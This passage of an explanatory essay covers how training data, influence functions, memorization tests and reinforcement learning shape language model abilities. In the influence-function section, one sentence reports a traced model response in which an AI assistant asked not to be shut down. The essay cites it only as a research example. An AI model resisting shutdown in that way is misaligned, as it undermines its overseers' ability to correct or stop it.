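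Loss is a much weaker guide to a model's score on any one test than to its average performance. When Xu and colleagues hid random tokens during training, the loss of their largest model fell only from 3.347 to 3.317. Yet its score rose by 10.2 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and by 2.2 points on SciQ, a science test. It improved on six of eight measures.

Some researchers thought that certain abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called these emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack but larger ones have. On MMLU, for instance, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. If abilities do appear suddenly, researchers could not use a smooth loss curve to predict what the next model could do.

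Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten tokens and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each token is equally likely to be right, independently of the others, the score is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
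|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that goes from 50% to 80% accuracy on each token has improved a great deal, but its score hardly rises when every token in a long answer must be right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, one of which requires an exact match. Yang and colleagues later had a similar problem with the erratic MMLU scores of their weaker models, so they measured how well the models predicted the questions together with the right answers, and this improved smoothly.

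Scoring doesn't fully explain why some abilities appear suddenly. Du and colleagues found that on MMLU and some mathematics tests, models stayed near chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, and that this threshold remained when they used smoother measures. They define an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears instead of by model size, so training on more text can produce one without adding parameters.

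A jump in a model's score can matter to users even when the scoring method causes it, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. This is one reason not to judge the value of data by loss alone. A small reduction in loss can come with a large improvement on some tasks. For example, the corrected formula predicts losses only 0.026 apart for Gopher and Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla did much better on MMLU.

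### How much of recent progress came from data

The computation that developers use to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which considers scale the main driver of progress. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has also fallen. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this improvement in efficiency, which range from about threefold to fourfold a year. If efficiency improves threefold, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold increase in computation each year. On a logarithmic scale, more computation accounts for about 60% of that increase and better efficiency for the rest.

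Neither share isolates the effect of data. Computation grows partly because developers train on more tokens, and efficiency includes gains from better text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers that modern language models use. The other was the shift to the balance that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, which counts as algorithmic progress but largely consisted of training smaller models on more text.

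*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) breaks down the causes of improvements in benchmark scores instead of loss. At the frontier, greater scale alone would have raised scores by 2.9 in log-odds (enough to take a score from 20% to 82%), which is more than they rose in total. Methods that spread across the industry added 0.7, while other differences between the models partly offset these gains. Among smaller models, performance stayed nearly constant while computation fell, because shared methods and methods specific to one company each made up for about half of the reduction. These figures suggest that scale better explains the performance of the best models and efficiency that of the smaller ones, but scale here includes both parameters and text.

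More detailed accounting may not produce a single figure for how much data contributes. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a shortage of text raises loss by the same amount for models of every size. Xu and colleagues found that this does not hold when unique text is scarce. Going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens helped their large models more than their small ones. Part of the gain therefore depends on having both more text and more parameters, and the share credited to data depends on which increase one counts first. The same difficulty affects Patel's attempt to infer the importance of data from how quickly companies catch up.

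It is easier to say what would help a particular model. Gopher needed more text. A small model already trained on 15 trillion tokens would usually gain more from extra parameters, better-chosen text or a better training method than from more text. Most of these estimates leave out any gains from later reinforcement learning.

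## Whether models repeat what they read or learn general procedures

Varying the amount of training text shows how text affects a model's average performance, but not what any one answer depends on. A model that correctly works out (7 − 4) × 7 may have read that problem with its answer, or it may have learned to subtract and multiply from thousands of other problems. A model has too little storage to memorize most of its corpus, but it could still have memorized this problem. To find out, researchers search the corpus for the text the model produced, estimate which documents contributed to an answer, or change the task so that a memorized answer would be wrong.

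### Searching the corpus for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches the public training data of the OLMo models for text that matches a model's response. The largest model's data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool's index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, so a computer can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each position in a response, the tool finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the corpus. It keeps the longest and most unusual runs and shows up to ten documents that contain each one. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

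In one example, OLMo solved a counting problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The line in which it calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared word for word in its tuning data. But this is a standard calculation, and the match doesn't show that the rest of the solution came from the same place. The developers warn against assuming that matching text in the data caused the model's output.

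A search for exact words can also miss copied code if its variables have been renamed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested one such tool, OLMoTrace, on code changed in this way. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but was ineffective on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupts the match.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by an OLMo model and found little word-for-word overlap with the corpus. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference.

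### Estimating the effect of one document

To test whether a document affected a model's answer, researchers could remove it from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. Influence functions, which Shalizi cites as evidence of retrieval, estimate the result without retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

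A model with a single parameter shows how influence functions work. Suppose it predicts the same temperature every day and its training data are nine days with an average of 20 degrees. If the loss is half the squared error, the best value for the parameter is 20. When a tenth day at 30 degrees is added, the slope of its loss pulls the parameter upwards with a strength of 10. How far the parameter moves also depends on how strongly the other days hold it in place, which is measured by the curvature of their average loss, here 1. The new day has one ninth of the weight of the others combined, so the estimated change is 10/9, or about 1.1 degrees. Retraining would give an average of 21, a change of 1 degree. The estimate is slightly too high because it assumes a constant pull, but the pull weakens as the parameter moves towards 30.

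For a language model, the formula is:

influence of document z on an answer = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L(z, θ) is the loss on the document, and f is a measure of the answer, such as the logarithm of its probability. ∇ means the slopes with respect to every parameter, and H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures. Read from right to left, the formula calculates how the document pushes on each parameter, converts those pushes into movements, and adds up their effects on the answer. With this choice of f, a positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

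For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use an approximation that treats the layers as independent. The method estimates the effect of a small change to a finished model, which can differ from the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of parameters that carry out an operation together. They also left out the attention parameters, ignored tuning and searched only part of the corpus.

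Some researchers doubt that the estimates are reliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples. A high score for a single document is therefore weak evidence. A consistent pattern across many documents and questions is stronger evidence, because random errors tend to cancel out, though systematic errors don't.

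One such pattern is that larger models draw more on passages that resemble a response in meaning rather than wording. Grosse and colleagues traced a response in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but had little to do with its subject. Those for the model with 52 billion parameters included the scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. But a passage's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt and response. A sentence that names a town and then its mayor would help a model say who the mayor is, but not which town that person runs.

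### Documents with answers and documents with methods

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they reason. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and the same pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines or linear equations. The researchers estimated how much each of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, influenced each answer. Ranking the whole corpus for even one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining.

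They looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but to only two reasoning questions, even when they counted answers whose steps were in separate documents. For the larger model, they found the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, answers to individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, were in the sample but in documents that were not especially influential.

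The most influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. The slope of the line through the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), so a line through (2, 3) and (5, 15) has a slope of 12/3, or 4. Documents giving this formula, in mathematics or code, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line.

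Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Some of the overlap among slope questions came from how the steps were laid out, but the researchers attribute most of it to the method. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show this overlap.

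Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that the documents that really mattered were too rare to appear in their sample, because the influential documents they found were so relevant and because subtraction with small numbers is not a rare subject. This is convincing for the tasks they used, but they chose tasks on which the models were right at least 80% of the time. For harder mathematics, a model might well depend on a few rare documents.

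A correct factual answer can also be partly an educated guess, much like a wrong one about an obscure poet's birthplace. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) scored an entire corpus of 160 billion tokens for its influence on a model with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary keyword search was better than the influence method at finding passages that contained a given fact. Yet the passages the influence method picked raised the probability of the right answer more when the model trained on them again. Many of these passages only made a certain kind of answer more likely. For example, text about other American colleges could help a model place Carleton College in the United States without mentioning Carleton. With larger models and more training, the influential passages more often contained the fact itself.

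### Comparing a model's choices with counts from the corpus

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) relied mainly on counting how often a phrase from a question and a related phrase from its answer occurred in the same training document. If "capital of Peru" occurs in 1,000 documents and 600 of them also contain "Lima", the counts give "Lima" a probability of 0.6. If a model is imitating its corpus, its own probabilities should rise and fall with such figures.

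Researchers tested Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public corpus of about 207 billion tokens. On trivia questions, the correlation between the models' probabilities and the number of times related phrases occurred together in the training data exceeded 0.35, and it grew with model size. On translation and school mathematics, there was no significant correlation. Larger models' translations also contained more pairs of phrases that never occurred together in a training document.

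The mathematics result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. The translation result is more informative. The models translated better from languages with more relevant phrase pairs in the corpus, so their skill depended on the corpus, but the number of pairs didn't predict which words they would choose.

These studies all start from a finished model and work backwards. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a more direct experiment that added worked solutions to the pretraining data of a model with about a billion parameters. Each solution had at most ten steps. The model did much better on such problems than a similar model without the extra data. It also solved some longer ones, including one with 11 steps, whose solution it can't have copied from those examples.

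Models can learn a method even from data with almost no factual content. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract, structured data and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The first stage helped them learn the later material better. Some of what a model needs for reasoning therefore doesn't depend on what people have written about the world.

### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

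A program that applies a rule exactly works equally well on common and rare inputs. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how common the input was. One test used the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Iqxx". Both are decoded the same way, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

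GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a common cipher. Given the same sentence in a rare cipher, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was a likely sequence of words, decoding 51% of messages correctly, compared with 13% when the answer was an unlikely sequence. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the models' training in next-word prediction. When the decoding of a few letters is uncertain, a model tends to choose words that usually go together, which corrects errors in ordinary sentences but causes errors in strange ones.

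*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks. In one test, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16. Addition in base 9 carries at nine instead of ten. In 27 + 35, for example, 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units, which gives a 3 and a carried 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it would be 62. The models of the time could do some of these sums but did clearly worse than in base 10, although the method is the same. They had evidently learned something narrower than the general method, or couldn't apply it reliably.

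### What reasoning models changed

All of these failures come from older models. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was.

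With o1-preview, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For instance, it formed acronyms correctly from the first letters of words 100% of the time, and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But it used far more tokens for the rarer second-letter task, and the accuracy gap returned on harder problems, such as sorting words that all start with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

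Shift ciphers can also help separate memory from method, because harder shifts aren't always rarer online. A model that counts through the alphabet should do worse on longer shifts, while one that relies on memory should do best on a shift of 13, which is long but common. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found signs of both counting and memory when models wrote out their steps. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), better instructions helped most on rare shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue past the end of the alphabet. The instructions also helped some of the weaker reasoning models.

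Reasoning training doesn't remove the problem in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models on questions with rules that contradicted what the models had learned. The models tended to apply the familiar rule instead. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of unusual arithmetic in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*. They gave eight open reasoning models problems in base 10 and base 7, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base 10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of the base 7 multiplication problems remained unsolved. The size of the numbers can't explain this, because a ten-digit number, for example, is smaller in base 7 than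 in base 10. But the models were small or medium-sized, and a limit of 10,240 tokens may have cut some calculations short.

Repeated attempts also showed that a low score can have different causes. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 8% of three-digit addition problems in base 7 on the first attempt but 98% within 32 attempts. It could evidently do the calculation but usually made a mistake. It never succeeded at multiplication with seven or more digits in base 7.

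Larger models also have trouble when a task is unfamiliar enough. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages, even with the documentation and, in some tests, error messages and several chances to correct the program. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python but only 11 labelled as Shakespeare, one of the five obscure languages.

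Sharma and Chopra interpret the gap as a failure to transfer programming skill to languages outside the training data. But their languages are also hard by design. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. An experienced Python programmer would struggle with them too, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of rarity and difficulty as cleanly as the ciphers do. The models also couldn't use the tools of a full coding agent, which might write a program to translate Python into the obscure language. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores don't show what the best systems can do now.

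### What it means to reflect the corpus

A model that has learned a method can give correct answers that appear nowhere in its corpus, which a model that only repeated sentences could not do. For example, the person who wrote the JavaScript function for lines contributed to answers about points that the function's documentation never mentioned. An answer that nobody wrote down can therefore still reflect the corpus, provided that people wrote enough for the model to work it out. This is a much weaker claim than that the model repeats what it read, and it's compatible with a model proving a theorem that nobody had proved before.

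The corpus also affects how reliably a model uses a method. People show similar frequency effects. Someone who grew up with base ten can learn to add in base nine, but will be slower at first and will sometimes carry at ten out of habit. This doesn't mean that they can't add, and the frequency effects in models likewise don't prove that models have no real methods, though some people take them as proof.

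A better test is whether extra steps or further attempts improve a model's answers. A model that only looks up answers can't use extra steps to produce one it never stored, but a model with an unreliable method should benefit from this extra work. It helped o1-preview on rare tasks and the small model adding in base 7, which is good evidence that they used a method there. Each task has to be checked separately, since 32 attempts did not help the same small model with long multiplication.

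## What reinforcement learning adds to the corpus

Reasoning models such as o1-preview learned partly from their own attempts at problems, through reinforcement learning. This training rewards right answers without showing the model how anyone reached them, so it might produce abilities the model could not have learned from any text in the corpus. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, and some think reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's existing abilities more reliable.

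### One round of practice

When a program can check the answers, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the earlier example of one round, a model got two of eight attempts right, for an average score of 0.25. GRPO, a common version, also divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation, which is about 0.43 here. This gives each right solution a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58, and training changes the probabilities of their tokens in proportion to these weights.

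The method is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same weight. If the model makes a mistake and corrects it before reaching a right solution, training reinforces the mistake too. Sutskever told Patel that on a long task, the model learns nothing from this kind of training until it has produced a complete solution to grade.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average of 0, so every weight is 0. The problem then has no effect on the parameters, as Cai, Fang and colleagues show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^8.

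| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, describes a training run on a task far beyond the base model's ability. The average reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps, and the model learned nothing.

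Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, looked for ways to train a model that never earns a reward. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its branches. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never succeeded on networks with ten branches of ten points each. Four training methods failed to change that, including three that seemed suited to the problem. The researchers then made half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five points, and the model learned to solve the hard version too, even with the simplest method. Easy networks with only two branches didn't help. The model often explored two branches and then gave an answer, which doesn't work when there are ten.

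### The case that training only sharpens

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k estimates the share of problems a model can solve at all. Training can raise one and lower the other, as in this invented two-problem test.

| | Accuracy on problem A | Accuracy on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
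|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions tuned with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The tuned models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its tuned version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, gradually fell.

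With hundreds of attempts, a model can get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the tuned model did for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since guessed code rarely passes a set of tests.

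On two competition problems, the base model was quite likely to write the tuned model's solutions itself. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, draws on reasoning that the base model already has. Distillation, by contrast, raised scores regardless of the number of attempts, and they attributed this gain to new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher. But that teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had itself gone through reinforcement learning, which may have produced some of those patterns.

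Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training on school mathematics. They trained simple classifiers to detect from the model's internal activity whether a calculation contained an error. The classifiers worked about equally well throughout, so training apparently did not change how the model represented errors. But the model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and such a small improvement might not need much internal change.

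### Tasks the base model could not do

Other experiments seem to show that reinforcement learning can add new abilities. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues described ProRL, an unusually long training run, and argued that it enabled a small model to solve some problems that its base model couldn't solve even with many attempts.

Some of the same researchers later tested ProRL with at least 1,024 attempts per question in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). ProRL solved 96% of hard graph-colouring puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. Across about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve.

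It is hard to know what a base model has already read about graph colouring. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using invented functions that change strings of letters. For example, one function might reverse a string and another repeat its last letter, so applying both in that order to "dog" gives "godd". A model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions then taught it to handle new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic steps. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

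When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single functions, the model got better at those but couldn't combine them, so the practice problems had to involve combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports much the same for mathematics, where models that had practised two skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

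Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game about sorting robots. Before reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of one family of problems in this language, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers first gave it partial credit for every test that a program passed, then switched to all-or-nothing scoring. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed all their tests. That share then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

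The most detailed evidence comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on rules for expanding and shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rules, for instance replacing "bae" with "a" in one step, although its pretraining data contained no merged steps. This learning could start because the training set also included easier problems, some of which the base model could already solve.

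### Whether the studies disagree

Most of these findings are compatible. Yue and colleagues tested the kinds of mathematics and programming that fill training corpora, while the clearest gains come from invented tasks that no corpus covers. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports both results for the same small models, which were pretrained on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@128 on problems of that length, but reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations did raise it on longer ones. The problems used for reinforcement learning had to be difficult for the models but not impossible.

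Pretraining mattered too. Reinforcement learning could not teach the models to handle word problems with a new setting if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. It could when the share was 1%, even though the pretraining examples were all very simple.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies emerge from reinforcement learning. They taught some models to solve problems in an unfamiliar number system by working forwards, some by working backwards, and some by a mix of the two. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on harder problems. The models that had seen both methods learned when to use each and got at least 95% right, while those that had seen only one levelled off at about 50% or 60% and never discovered the other. So reinforcement learning can merge familiar steps into a new procedure in one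 experiment and fail to find a fairly simple alternative in another.

The fall in pass@k also seems to be partly a side effect of how developers train models. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment, accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

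Chen and colleagues then trained a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave each failure a score of −1 and did not subtract the group average, so training could make the failed attempts less likely and leave more probability for other attempts.

They also found that after ordinary training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. The base model may have been able to solve some of these too, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row more than three quarters of the time.

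The remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as new. A language model gives every token some probability, so any solution has some chance of appearing, as Wu and colleagues note. An untrained network that gave equal probability to 250,624 tokens would write a particular 100-token proof about once in 10^540 attempts, but nobody would say that it could already prove the theorem. We therefore have to limit the number of attempts before we can say that a base model "already" has an ability. The ProRL model's skill at graph colouring looks mostly new with a limit of one attempt, but not new at all with a limit of 2,048.

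Sharpening existing skills can also amount to discovery. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time without learning any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that reinforcement learning creates new abilities out of sub-tasks the base model can already solve. It is reasonable to call these abilities new, since people credit a mathematician with a new proof even when every step follows a familiar rule.

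### Learning without human examples

A very strict definition of "new" would also exclude the strategies learned by AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. A random player could in principle have made every one of its moves. But AlphaZero started with random parameters and learned to play better than the best humans by playing only against itself, so its strategies did not come from a record of human play.

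AlphaZero could start from random play because self-play gives a useful signal at every level of skill. When two beginners play Go at random, one of them still wins, and the winner's moves are slightly better on average. The opponent then improves along with the player. Mathematics problems don't adjust to the solver, and an untrained network would practically never write a correct answer. A language model therefore needs pretraining, or a substitute for it, before any of its attempts succeed.

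*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted self-play to language models. One model both invents tasks and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then works out one of the three from the other two. It earns a reward for each right answer and a separate reward for inventing tasks of suitable difficulty. Inventing a task it always or never solves earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward for inventing a task is 1 minus the success rate, so a task it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This encourages the model to invent tasks it can only just solve.

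Absolute Zero used no human-written problems in its reinforcement learning, yet it raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a version specialized in code. The "zero" refers only to this stage. Both models had already learned Python and a good deal of mathematics in pretraining, so the results show that a model can improve without human-written practice problems, but not that it can do without a corpus. Larger models also gained more, with overall average scores rising by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

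### How much expert work training needs

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data. A developer uses computation to generate many attempts, uses a checker to find the good ones, and trains the model to predict them, much as it predicts text from the internet. This works only if the model has some chance of success at the start. Patel concludes that developers need huge amounts of expert work in every field they want a model to master.

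Patel's examples come from job listings at companies that sell such data. The companies are hiring people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and management consultants to write up market research. These experts produce sample work, explain their reasoning and write grading criteria. Patel says that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

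The description of reinforcement learning as data generation better fits a simpler method, in which a developer keeps the model's successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. When Abdulsalam and colleagues compared the two, imitation improved faster at first but then levelled off, partly because a successful attempt can contain invalid steps, which the model then copies. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, which a collection of good examples leaves out, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures than in successes.

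Patel is right that a model must sometimes succeed to learn from rewards, but experts are only one way to get it started. Easier problems were enough to get models started on finding paths through networks, and partial credit was enough for the puzzle language. A few worked solutions can also help a lot. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

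These methods all involved tasks with exact answers. No simple program can tell whether a securities filing is good, and a lawyer's judgement is hard to break down into easier exercises with clear answers. Patel's argument is more convincing for this kind of work. Sutskever has also heard that all the companies have teams that only produce new tasks for reinforcement learning. He suspects that they often take their ideas from benchmarks, which could explain why models do better on tests than in practice.

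The spending is good evidence that expert data is useful, but it doesn't prove that models need it to learn these skills. A company might pay for thousands of examples because that is faster than finding a training method that needs fewer.

### What people supply and what a checker supplies

The phrase "human data" covers several contributions that differ in how much people have to know.

| Source of the training signal | What people supply | What they don't need to know |
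|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | A complete solution | – |
| Answer keys | The final answer | How the model should reach it |
| Ratings | A judgement of which output is better | How to produce the better one |
| Grading criteria and software tests | A description of success | A solution that meets it |
| Running a program, or a proof checker | The rules of a programming language or of logic | The result |

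Worked examples add to the corpus, and a model that only imitates them is still learning from people as before. Ratings can help a model improve on what the raters could write, but they also pass on the raters' mistakes. A confident wrong answer that most raters prefer will get a high score. Many mathematics problems used in reinforcement learning come with an answer key, so somebody already knew the answer even if the model found its own method of reaching it.

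When a computer runs a program or checks a proof, the result can be new to everyone. People designed the proof checker and usually chose the statement to prove, but they don't have to know whether a proof exists. Such checks let researchers confirm proofs that AI found in 2026. Learning from these results is the closest language models come to Sutton's idea of learning from what happens rather than from what people say, although a proof checker can teach a much narrower range of things than an animal's surroundings can.

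The result of each attempt, a pass or a fail, carries at most 1 bit of information, and only about 0.01 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A token of English text carries about 3 or 4 bits, and one attempt at a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens. This is consistent with Sutskever's remark that each attempt produces relatively little learning, and it helps explain why developers still start by training on a corpus.

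A checker also guarantees only what it examines. An answer key will accept a right answer reached by a bad argument, and training then reinforces the argument too. A proof checker examines every step, so a model can't earn a reward with an invalid proof unless the checker has a flaw.

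## How much data a child needs compared with a model

Before reinforcement learning begins, a base model has trained on trillions of tokens, far more than a child needs to learn to talk, argue and do arithmetic. The size of the difference is hard to estimate because people also learn from what they see and do, and an adult and a model don't learn the same things.

### Counting the words

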